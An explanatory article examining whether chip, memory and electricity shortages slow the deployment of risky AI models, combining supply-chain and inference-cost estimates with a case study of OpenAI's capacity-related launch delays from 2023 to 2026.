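# Do compute and power shortages slow the deployment of risky AI?

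## What it would mean for a shortage to slow AI deployment

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their models on specialised chips in large data centres. Since 2023 they have repeatedly lacked the chips, memory, electricity or building space to serve everyone who wanted to use the models. These resources, which together provide computing power for AI, are usually called compute. In late March 2026, for example, some of the heaviest users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

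Some of the models in short supply could also do serious harm, for instance by helping a criminal break into computer networks. A shortage might unintentionally slow their use, because with fewer chips, fewer people could use a dangerous model and everyone else would have longer to prepare. Or it might only change who uses AI, where and for what, and leave the total risk about the same. In this debate, deployment means any use of a model, whether by the public, selected customers or staff at the company that made it. It is risky when the model's misuse or misbehaviour could cause serious harm.

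### Why every use costs compute

Most internet services can charge a flat monthly fee because a heavy user costs them hardly more than a light one. But an AI provider's costs rise with use, as Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who formerly led work on compute at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, explained to Scientific American. Someone who uses a model ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. If ten times as many people each use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to 100 times the compute.

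The reason is the way a model produces an answer, a process called inference. The model writes one token at a time (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word), and for each one the chips must read through its stored parameters again. Serving many people at once saves work because the chips can use each reading for all of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the limit of this saving for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose parameters fill about 500 gigabytes. In its simplified calculation, the saving runs out at about 870 simultaneous users for each rack of 72 Nvidia chips, and adding more users after that slows everyone down. For the longer requests typical of coding agents, it runs out at about 130 users.

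Heim's factor of ten for heavier use may be too low. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than a simple text answer. Efficiency is also improving fast, but demand for tokens is probably growing faster than the capacity to produce them, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

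### From silicon to socket

A software company can copy a program as often as it likes, but every chip has to be manufactured. The first step is fabrication, in which circuits are printed on silicon wafers to make the logic dies that do the calculating. The Taiwanese firm TSMC does about 90 percent of the most advanced fabrication. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that this step happens about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Packaging follows about eight weeks later. TSMC mounts the dies on a thin layer of silicon, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which holds data and feeds it to the dies quickly. That memory comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and it has to be on hand before packaging can begin.

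The finished chips then need a building that can supply their power and bear their weight. According to the IEA, a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households by 2027, and a rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck. Finally, the building needs a connection to the electricity grid. The IEA reviewed upcoming data centres location by location and found that grid constraints could delay around 20 percent of the capacity that developers plan to build by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, concludes that energy bottlenecks will likely not prevent the growth of compute this decade. The two can both be right, since total compute can grow even if some projects are late.

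Every one of these steps is necessary, so the scarcest sets the output of the whole chain:

working chips = min(logic dies, packaging, memory, data centre space, grid power)

with each term counted in the number of chips it could support. Take some invented figures. In a given quarter there are dies for 3 million chips, packaging for 2 million, memory for 1.5 million, and buildings and power for 1.8 million. Then 1.5 million chips go to work. Doubling the output of dies changes nothing at all. Doubling the memory helps, but only up to 1.8 million, where buildings and power take over as the limit.

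The actual supply chain has behaved much like this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory became the main constraint. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Logic dies were less of a constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12 percent of advanced logic, so they could still get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. That room to expand has been shrinking. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June 2026, as quoted by Wang (2026) in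 *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. By September, both TSMC's most advanced fabrication and its packaging were in short supply, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

Compute also varies in type, so one company can have chips to spare while another company's customers go short. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that in November 2026 SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, cut its prices for small clusters by 20 to 35 percent, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes 2026, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*). A few days later, subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan complained that their limits had dropped by 40 percent (McNeal 2026, *Google AI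 Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits*).

### Who goes without

When compute is short, companies ration it. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* lists many of the methods in use by spring 2026. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) adds another case, drawing on the Financial Times. The methods differ widely in whom they shut out.

| Method | Example | Who goes without |
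|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | OpenAI set daily limits for Plus subscribers (Tech Brew) | The heaviest users; a light user may never notice |
| Metering by time of day | Anthropic made allowances run down faster from 8 am to 2 pm Eastern time on weekdays (Tech Brew) | People who have to work in those hours |
| Price tiers | OpenAI sells plans at $100 and $200 a month (Tech Brew) | People who can't pay |
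| Less free access | Google restricted free use of Gemini 3 after a surge in demand (Tech Brew) | People who pay nothing |
| Weaker default models | Anthropic began to offer a smaller model, Claude Sonnet, by default (Scientific American) | People who leave the settings alone |
| Blocks on outside tools | Anthropic stopped OpenClaw and some other tools from drawing on flat-rate plans (Scientific American) | People who run such tools at a flat price |
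| Caps on business customers | Google limited Meta's use of Gemini (Constantin) | Firms that depend on another company's model |
| Closing a product | OpenAI scrapped its video generator Sora, partly to free compute (Tech Brew) | Everyone who used it |

A company can also use waiting lists or stagger a launch, so that some customers have to wait for access. Or it can reward off-peak use instead of penalizing peak use. For two weeks in March 2026, Anthropic doubled most subscribers' usual allowance outside busy hours, according to *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026).

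These methods sort people by money, patience and volume of use, regardless of what they want the model for. Someone with bad intentions may have plenty of money and patience and little need for heavy use. The choice of method still affects who can use the model and how much. Heim's impression in spring 2026 was that companies preferred limits to higher prices, so that everybody could have some access. Such limits cut back the heaviest use and keep the number of users high. Higher prices tend to reduce the number of users while leaving a well-funded heavy user almost unaffected.

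### Three questions to ask of any shortage

Rationing shows that somebody got less than they wanted. To show that a shortage slowed risky deployment takes more, and three questions cover most of it:

1. Would more compute have brought an earlier or wider release?
2. How long did the delay last?
3. Did it fall on risky deployment?

We can't observe whether more compute would have changed a release, so the evidence has to be indirect. The best evidence is probably timing. If a company gets new capacity, nothing else changes, and it widens access within days, then compute was very likely the binding constraint, the one input whose increase would have brought the release forward. A company's own statement that it ran out of chips is weaker evidence, because it flatters the company by implying that its product is popular. Users' complaints don't settle the matter either, because users can't always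 tell a shortage from a software fault. When Claude's limits began to drain quickly in March 2026, many subscribers suspected a bug, according to MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026). A company can also be short of chips while something else holds up the release, such as a failed safety test or a legal problem, in which case more chips would not have brought the release forward.

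The length of a delay matters because it limits what people can do in the meantime. A few weeks might let software makers fix the flaws that a new model is good at finding, and a few years might let governments write rules. Delays also shrink because the same task needs less and less computing. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen by a factor of ten or more each year. If that trend holds, a task that now takes ten times the electricity someone can spare will be within their reach in about a year, even if no new power stations are built. A shortage would therefore have to get steadily worse to keep a fixed ability out of people's hands.

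A shortage's effect on safety also depends on which uses it delays. OpenAI's closure of Sora took away a way for many people to make videos, but it hardly affected anyone's ability to attack a power grid. Some shortages may also delay protective work. Meta had used Gemini to remove harmful content and scams from its platforms, according to Constantin, before Google's cap forced it to use fewer tokens. If a shortage delays uses like this but not dangerous ones, it reduces safety overall.

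### Where the demand goes

Demand that a company turns away doesn't just vanish. It can end up in four places, and only some of them involve less risk.

In the simplest case, a shortage delays deployment. People wait for the model and use nothing comparable in the meantime, so total use is lower during that period. Anyone hoping that shortages will happen to slow risky AI would need evidence of this kind of delay.

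A shortage often just moves chips from one use to another. OpenAI was closing Sora just as its coding assistant, Codex, reached four million developers a week, so it had an obvious use for the freed chips. Such reallocation need not reduce total use. Epoch AI expects more of it: as the price of large models rises, companies may reserve them for the most productive work, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller models. That could be a problem for safety, because coding agents act for long stretches with little supervision. If their users outbid casual users for the best models, a shortage would shift use toward the kind that worries safety researchers more.

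Those everyday users are an example of substitution, in which people who can't get the model they want use another. Some of Anthropic's business customers switched to competitors because of its frequent outages, according to Tech Brew. Meta has been moving work from Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, though it also wanted to depend less on outside companies. Others can turn to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. The effect on risk depends on the substitute. A weaker model may be less dangerous, but a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is more dangerous than the one the user couldn't get. If the substitute's weights are open, its developer also can't cut off a user who misuses it.

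The last possibility is a backlog, in which users wait for new capacity and the postponed use comes all at once when it arrives. The shortage does delay deployment, but afterwards deployment may grow faster than it would have without the shortage, and the people who monitor for misuse then face a sudden increase in use instead of what might have been a gradual one. It is fair to count a backlog as a slowdown only if people did something useful during the delay.

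A single shortage can have all of these effects at once, with some customers waiting and others leaving. If reallocation and substitution don't reduce total risk, they amount to redistribution, which is the main alternative to the idea that shortages make AI safer.

### Shortages and deliberate limits

Nobody set these limits in order to hold AI back, but companies helped create them by choosing to be careful with money. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that losing customers for a while is better than bankrupting the company by overestimating demand. Heim describes the same caution at TSMC, which can't afford to build factories that stand half idle.

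A deliberate limit differs from a shortage because somebody wants the restriction itself. A company may withhold a model it considers dangerous, or a government may use export controls to restrict the sale of chips, or access to them, across borders. Unlike a shortage, such limits can target particular users or uses and can stay in force after the chips arrive. Some limits fall between the two. The IEA notes that several jurisdictions paused new data centres while grid operators worked through a backlog of connection requests. Those pauses were deliberate, but their purpose was to protect the grid.

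Government limits and market shortages also affect each other. In December 2024 Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers. New American export controls then closed that market, and by the second half of 2025 the four big American chip designers were taking nearly all of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI. Something similar may be happening again. Parekh reports that in November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected new American rules against Chinese companies' use of chips in Southeast Asian data centres to send more of those chips to the United States. That would ease a shortage for American developers.

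## How much AI the world's chips can run, and how fast demand is growing

Measuring a shortage requires estimates of both how much the chips can do and how much people want from them. The first is easier to estimate because Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications and analysts track how many it sells. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla used this information to work out how many tokens per second the newest chips could produce if they all ran the same model. Epoch AI published their article in a series of individual authors' views that its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls informal and opinionated. But they show every step, so readers can easily see what the answer depends on.

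The model is Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters and was then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. The chips are all the Nvidia GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, in racks of 72. A typical request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. Every user must get at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that feels acceptable.

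### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all 8,000 tokens of the prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In the second, called decoding, the model writes the answer, and the chips must read both the parameters and the KV cache for every new token.

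In both stages the chips do arithmetic and also move data from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. They can do the two things at once, so the slower one sets the pace:

time for a stage = max(arithmetic time, data-moving time)

During prefill, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters. A rack reads the 500 gigabytes of parameters once, in less than a millisecond, and uses them on thousands of tokens. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user, so a hundred users need about 100 milliseconds.

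Decoding spends more time reading memory than doing arithmetic, because each pass through the parameters yields just one token per user. At 576 terabytes a second, a pass takes 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore requires 868 milliseconds to read the parameters, plus about half a millisecond per user to read the KV cache. The arithmetic takes only about half a millisecond per user.

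Those 868 milliseconds are the same for one user as for 500, hence the saving from serving many people together. Providers can also overlap the stages. While the memory is busy with one group's answers, the idle arithmetic circuits start on the next group's prompts. With B users, the rack then finishes a round of 1,000-token answers in:

round time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

With a single user, the formula gives a round of 870 milliseconds, or about 1,150 tokens a second for the whole rack. With 100 users, the round is only slightly longer, at 919 milliseconds, and output rises to almost 109,000 tokens a second. Output peaks at 667,000 tokens a second at the rack's limit of about 870 users, because the two terms are equal at that point and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

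Another technique, speculative decoding, gets a rack close to its maximum output with fewer users. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. Each correct guess saves a reading of the parameters. This roughly triples the speed of writing when memory is the limit, but it doesn't speed up the reading of prompts, so the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times. With speculative decoding and more detailed accounting, the theoretical output of a rack is a little over 600,000 tokens a second.

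Real racks fall short of that. Emberson and Sevilla compared their formula with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version with apparently the same design, from InferenceX, a public collection run by SemiAnalysis. The formula fit best when it assumed that the chips reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30 percent of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lower the estimate for a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens a second. This is probably the least certain step in the calculation. Before the correction, the formula overestimated the test results fivefold on average, and even the largest tests involved systems much smaller than a full rack. The error was smaller at high output, where a busy provider would operate.

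### From one rack to the world

Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks by the end of 2025. If each generates 400,000 tokens a second, together they could generate almost 11 billion. Adding 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks brings the total to about 20 billion tokens a second. Longer prompts sharply reduce this total.

| Prompt length | Typical use | Output of all these chips, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
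| 8,000 tokens | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | An average request from a coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | A long agent session | 500 million |

From the top row to the bottom row, the prompt gets 16 times longer and output falls by a factor of 40. This is partly because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. That part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt 16 times as long needs about 256 times as much of it. The KV cache also grows, from about 280 megabytes per user to more than 4 gigabytes, and the rack has to read it for every token of the answer. With only 120 such users, the caches together are as large as the model itself, so sharing each reading of the parameters among users saves much less.

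The bottom row may underestimate how much agent use the world's chips can support. Emberson and Sevilla treat each request as a separate exchange, but a coding agent resends much of the same text at every step, and the provider can keep the KV cache for that text instead of rebuilding it.

The whole table also counts only GB200s and GB300s, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the true total was higher. But the calculation assumes that all of these chips answer requests, though companies also need chips for training and experiments. The leading developers also don't have many of the chips, and Epoch AI concludes in a separate analysis that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The leading closed models are probably also larger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model of April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per output token, and Emberson and Sevilla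 infer that it is significantly bigger. A company that wants to offer a frontier model for long agent tasks therefore has far less capacity than one would expect from the figure of 20 billion.

### Demand and its proxies

Emberson and Sevilla look at the tokens that companies already process, because nobody can observe demand directly. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. The research group Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion a second. These counts very likely include the tokens that models read as well as those they write. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, they write about 560 million of those 5 billion tokens. That is a small fraction of the 20 billion a second that the chips could write for prompts of that length. So the world as a whole was not clearly short of chips in May 2026.

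The world's chips could fall short if everyone used AI as much as its heaviest users do. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens each per day. Apple reportedly let some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and in 2025 almost half of developers used AI daily. If all of those daily users matched the Meta average or the Apple limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the chips could just about generate 4 billion, leaving little for everyone else. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, 4 billion is eight times their capacity.

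Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has Exponential View's total. Ojha reports in *The Compute Crunch* that OpenAI's service for software developers went from about 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute in five months, a rate of ninefold a year. The world's chips' total arithmetic speed grows about 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed 4.1-fold. In the long run the slower of the two sets the limit, so Epoch AI projects that capacity for a fixed model will grow 3.4-fold a year.

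At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year. Demand would use up a tenfold surplus of chips in a little over two years. In the heavy coding case, where supply is 6 billion tokens and demand is 4 billion, it would use up the thin margin in four or five months.

This comparison is flawed, though, because the tenfold figure counts tokens that companies actually served, and those can't outgrow the chips for long unless many chips were idle to begin with or each token takes less compute to produce over time. Emberson and Sevilla suspect that smaller and more efficient models made much of the growth possible. They don't know which models the tokens came from, and they point out that prices also changed over the period. They would need to know how fast demand grew for a model of fixed size at a fixed price, which nobody has measured. Their conclusion that a compute crunch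 is near, "if not already here", is fairly convincing for long agent tasks on large models but much weaker for ordinary chatbot use.

### Dearer chips, cheaper tokens

Token prices for large models have fallen so far. Emberson and Sevilla predicted that they would rise, as they should if demand for the models outruns the capacity to serve them. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell. According to Parekh, rents for Nvidia's B200 chip rose by 48 percent from late August to late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 percent.

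Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the cheaper models involve using fewer chips. In a price war, companies may be accepting larger losses, in which case token prices are a poor guide to how scarce chips are.

However, AI has been getting more efficient for years. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, a better model than GPT-4, it charged between a sixth and a quarter of GPT-4's launch price. Some gains come from model design. Kimi K2.6 stores its KV cache in compressed form, which takes three or four times as much arithmetic in one part of the decoding stage but greatly reduces the data to be moved, so it helps when memory is the limit. Customers also save money by choosing smaller models. "You can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done," Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp,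 told Phillips. The businesses that use AI most were slowing their spending fastest.

Total use still surged. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that using coal more efficiently led people to burn more of it. Greater efficiency therefore may not end a chip shortage, because new uses can take up the chips it frees. But each task keeps needing fewer chips, so even a lasting shortage may not keep any single AI ability scarce for long.

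### Turning a shortfall into a delay

Suppose a company has enough chips for only 70 percent of the use it planned, a shortfall of 30 percent. If its capacity grows by a fixed factor each year, then after t years it can serve (1 − shortfall) × growth^t of the original plan. The delay ends when that product reaches 1. Solving for t gives:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − shortfall)) / ln(annual growth)

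At growth of 3.4 times a year, a 30 percent shortfall causes a delay of 0.357/1.224 = 0.29 years, or about three and a half months. The table also gives the delay for slower growth and for a case that adds a threefold gain in efficiency, which is an invented figure.

| Shortfall | Capacity doubles each year | Capacity grows 3.4 times a year | Capacity grows 3.4 times a year and each task needs a third as much compute each year |
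|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 30% | 6 months | 3.5 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 23 months | 12 months |

Even a severe shortfall delays deployment by months rather than years, unless growth slows a lot. At today's rate of growth, halving the available chips would give software makers and governments about seven more months.

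The formula assumes a fixed goal. If demand grows tenfold a year while capacity grows 3.4 times, a company that can serve 70 percent of its customers' requests now will be able to serve only 24 percent of them in a year. The shortage would get worse, even though capacity would meet today's demand after three and a half months. A fixed goal is often the right assumption for questions of risk, which turn on when a given dangerous use becomes feasible.

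It also assumes that compute is the binding constraint, that the company's share of the world's chips stays the same, and that the company keeps giving the model the same fraction of its chips. It treats growth as smooth too, but in practice capacity arrives in large blocks, so a single lease could close a 50 percent gap in a week and a delayed building could keep it open for a year.

Growth of 3.4 times a year may not last either. According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that shipments of AI chips would rise 61 percent in 2026, from 10.1 million to 16.3 million, and 43 percent in 2027, to 23.3 million. With shipments growing that slowly, capacity can keep growing 3.4 times a year in the long run only if each year's chips are more than twice as fast as the last year's. 马 (2026) reports in *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* that in late November SemiAnalysis cut its forecast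 of world spending on AI chips in 2028 from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion. SemiAnalysis cited weaker momentum in demand, tighter financing and the outcome of the American midterm elections, which it expects to hamper data centre construction. Such a slowdown would make any given shortfall last longer, but weaker demand would also make shortfalls less likely.

### What is scarce in late 2026

Memory is probably still the scarcest component, although packaging has tightened again. Ordinary computer memory competes with high-bandwidth memory for factory space, so its price is a useful indicator. According to Martin Alderson's blog, the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. *AI Stock Crash* (Petrov, 2026) found that memory prices were still climbing a year later, even after a steep fall in chipmakers' shares.

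New chip factories take years to build, so more spending can't end the chip shortage quickly. Scientific American reported that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that its customers were still asking for more. Alderson doesn't expect the shortage to ease much until 2028, when many new chip factories should be running.

The shortage has also spread to parts that used to be plentiful. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Bullwhip*, traces it from AI chips in 2023 to memory and flash storage in 2024 and 2025, then to ordinary processors in late 2025 and hard disks in 2026. When buyers spend heavily on one component, suppliers of the next get too little money, and the resulting shortage takes years to appear. At some sites, power is the main constraint. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that some finished AI hardware was sitting in warehouses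 in autumn 2026 for lack of electricity.

Chip rents are the quickest way to see whether the shortage is easing or worsening. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for Nvidia's H100 had risen by 40 percent by spring 2026. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and old hardware normally gets cheaper, so the increase was a strong sign of scarcity. Rents climbed again in the autumn and then slipped. Parekh reports that by late November, the B300 had fallen by 24 percent from its mid-October level on the index kept by Ornn, which tracks rental deals, and the B200 had fallen by about 9 percent from its early November level. SpaceX cut the hourly rent of its newer Nvidia chips for small clusters from $15 or more to between $10 and $12, about what its biggest customers already paid.

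Sources disagree about what these falls mean. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some AI start-ups have begun to resell chip time they rented and can't use, though this market is still small. By contrast, Ornn's head of markets, quoted in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), saw a one-time dip when the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The same article reports that Ornn's B200 price rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in the three months to early December, while SemiAnalysis's rose less, from $5.52 to $6.62.

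The shortage has eased since its autumn peak, but chips still cost more to rent than they did at the end of the summer. EconoTimes reported that the price falls Musk described applied to groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer, not to the tightly connected clusters that were getting more expensive. Musk has chips to rent out, which is a reason for some caution about his account, but it is consistent with SpaceX's own price cuts.

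A small group of chips can run an open-weight model. At $11 per chip per hour, a rack of 72 costs about $790 an hour. If it ran Kimi K2.6 at 400,000 tokens a second, it would generate 1.44 billion tokens an hour, for about 55 cents per million. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, output would fall about fortyfold and the cost would rise to around $22 per million. Lower rents may therefore first benefit people who run open-weight models on a rack or two, while a company preparing to launch a frontier model to millions of users still has to compete for large clusters.

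## OpenAI, 2023 to 2026: launches staggered for lack of chips

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tends to announce shortages himself, usually on social media and often within days of a launch. His statements make it possible to date several delays that OpenAI blamed on a lack of capacity.

| Date | What OpenAI held back | Who had to wait | Who had access meanwhile | Length of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
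| 14 November 2023 | New subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus | New customers | Existing subscribers | 29 days |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Plus subscribers | Pro subscribers and developers | 6 days |
| 25 March 2025 | Image generation in ChatGPT | Free users | Paying subscribers | 7 days |
| 14 August 2025 | Unnamed models better than GPT-5 | Everyone outside OpenAI | Nobody outside OpenAI | Unknown |

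### Delays of days and weeks

The first delay followed a developer conference on 6 November 2023, where OpenAI introduced custom versions of ChatGPT that subscribers could build for particular tasks. Use surged, and by the middle of the month ChatGPT had had outages on six days, according to The Independent. Altman then paused new sign-ups because the surge had "exceeded our capacity", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023). On 13 December he announced that sign-ups were open again and thanked people for waiting while OpenAI found more GPUs, the chips that run its models. During the pause, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, remained available to existing subscribers and to developers, who could pay for it by the token.

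GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a chip shortage delaying a wider release. OpenAI released it first to developers and to subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan. Altman wrote that he had wanted to include the $20 Plus plan but that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", as Quartz reported. He expected tens of thousands more GPUs the following week, and OpenAI began giving Plus subscribers access on 5 March. The promised chips and the wider release came in the same week, and nothing else about the model is known to have changed. Anyone unwilling to wait six days could still pay for Pro. Altman also warned that GPT-4.5, though OpenAI's largest chat model so far, would not set records on benchmarks.

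The image generator was so popular that OpenAI postponed free access to it. On 27 March 2025 Altman announced temporary limits while the company made the tool more efficient, and said free users would soon get three images a day, according to TechRadar's *‘Our GPUs are melting’*. Free users got the tool on 1 April, NE Herald reported. More efficient software and a tight daily cap may have helped end the delay as much as any new chips.

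On the same day Altman warned that capacity problems would delay other releases too, but OpenAI still released its next major models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April. GPT-5 was delayed. Altman wrote on 4 April that it was still a few months away, partly because OpenAI wanted enough capacity for the demand it expected. He also said that combining the model's features had been harder than expected, and that the extra time would make GPT-5 much better. It is therefore hard to tell how much sooner OpenAI would have released GPT-5 with more chips.

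In the three delays with a known length, OpenAI shut out people who paid little or nothing, or who hadn't subscribed in time. The most capable version of each product was on sale throughout. Anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-4.5 could avoid the wait by paying an extra $180. The delays probably reduced total use for a few weeks. But the products were a chatbot, a set of tools for customising it and an image generator, and nobody is known to have used the extra days to prepare for misuse.

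### The models that OpenAI could not offer

Altman's remark in August 2025 was different because it concerned the models themselves. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes an on-the-record dinner that he and other executives had with reporters a week after GPT-5 launched. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told the reporters that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them. If he was right, a chip shortage was keeping OpenAI's most capable models from the whole public, including people who would have paid a lot for them.

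This would be the kind of slowdown that someone worried about risky AI might hope for, but it is very hard to check. Altman didn't name the models or say when OpenAI would otherwise have released them. He was also arguing for enormous spending on data centres. Without $300 billion worth of them, he said, "we just keep disappointing our customers", as quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025).

OpenAI's growth gives a rough idea of how long such a delay could last. Its compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to figures from its finance chief, Sarah Friar, in The American Bazaar. That is a factor of 9.5 in two years, or about 3.1 a year. Suppose that one of the better models needed twice as much compute per answer as GPT-5, and that OpenAI wanted to offer it to the same people for the same amount of use. At that rate of growth, its compute would double in:

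ln(2) / ln(3.1) = 0.61 years, or a little over seven months

If the model needed four times as much compute, the wait would be about 15 months. Efficiency gains would shorten these delays, and user growth would lengthen them.

However, OpenAI could have released a better model to a limited group, as it had done with GPT-4.5 six months earlier. It could have sold the model to Pro subscribers, or to businesses at a high price. It apparently chose not to, which suggests that the models were extremely expensive to run or weren't ready for sale. Altman may also have meant only that OpenAI couldn't offer them to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. In that case, a lack of chips alone doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't release them to fewer people.

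### Sora and the projects not pursued

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its video generator, Sora. The app and website were to shut on 26 April, while developers could keep using the model in their own products until 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted to move compute to coding tools and business customers.

OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora. By January, downloads had fallen by 45 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, blames strong competition and sceptical investors as well as the compute Sora used. With more chips, OpenAI might have kept Sora going for longer, but it might still have dropped an expensive product that was losing its audience.

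It isn't clear how much compute the closure freed. The engineering body IET reports that Sora had settled at about 750,000 daily users, and cites estimates that a clip of five to ten seconds takes about 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity. If each user made one clip a day, Sora would have drawn 31 megawatts on average, less than 2 percent of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. At ten clips each, it would have drawn about 310 megawatts, or 16 percent. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, would hardly have noticed an extra 31 megawatts, but 310 would have been a substantial gain.

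Unlike the earlier delays, the closure took the product away from everyone, whatever they paid. It may have prevented some harm, since people can use realistic video to deceive others, though they could also turn to Sora's competitors. But OpenAI had plenty of other uses for the chips. In Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the company's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and that it didn't have enough compute even for those. The second priority is more worrying for safety, because a model that can solve hard problems in software can also find ways to break into it. In this case the shortage led OpenAI to give up a video product and concentrate on more capable models.

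Friar, too, has said that OpenAI is not pursuing some projects because it lacks compute. In a June 2026 interview, she gave Sora as an example of the difficult choices this forces, according to a summary by Shortform (2026). Such decisions could slow deployment more than all the staggered launches combined, but the delay is hard to measure because a project that never starts has no launch date. If Sora is typical, though, OpenAI is giving up the projects furthest from its main work and would cut its most capable general models last.

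### Delays for safety

OpenAI's launches in the late summer of 2026 looked similar, but the company gave a different reason. In August it slowed the release of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking ability, TechSpot reported. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can attack well-defended computer systems without being told how, according to an article on the website of US Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI also paused its largest training run and did not say when it would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

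OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and ChatGPT's paying users were to follow over the next few days. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, confirms that the model meets the Critical threshold and describes the precautions. The launch version refuses to write working attacks on software flaws, and automatic monitors can stop suspicious activity. OpenAI did not mention a shortage of chips, and it included Astra in existing subscription allowances, with the option to buy more.

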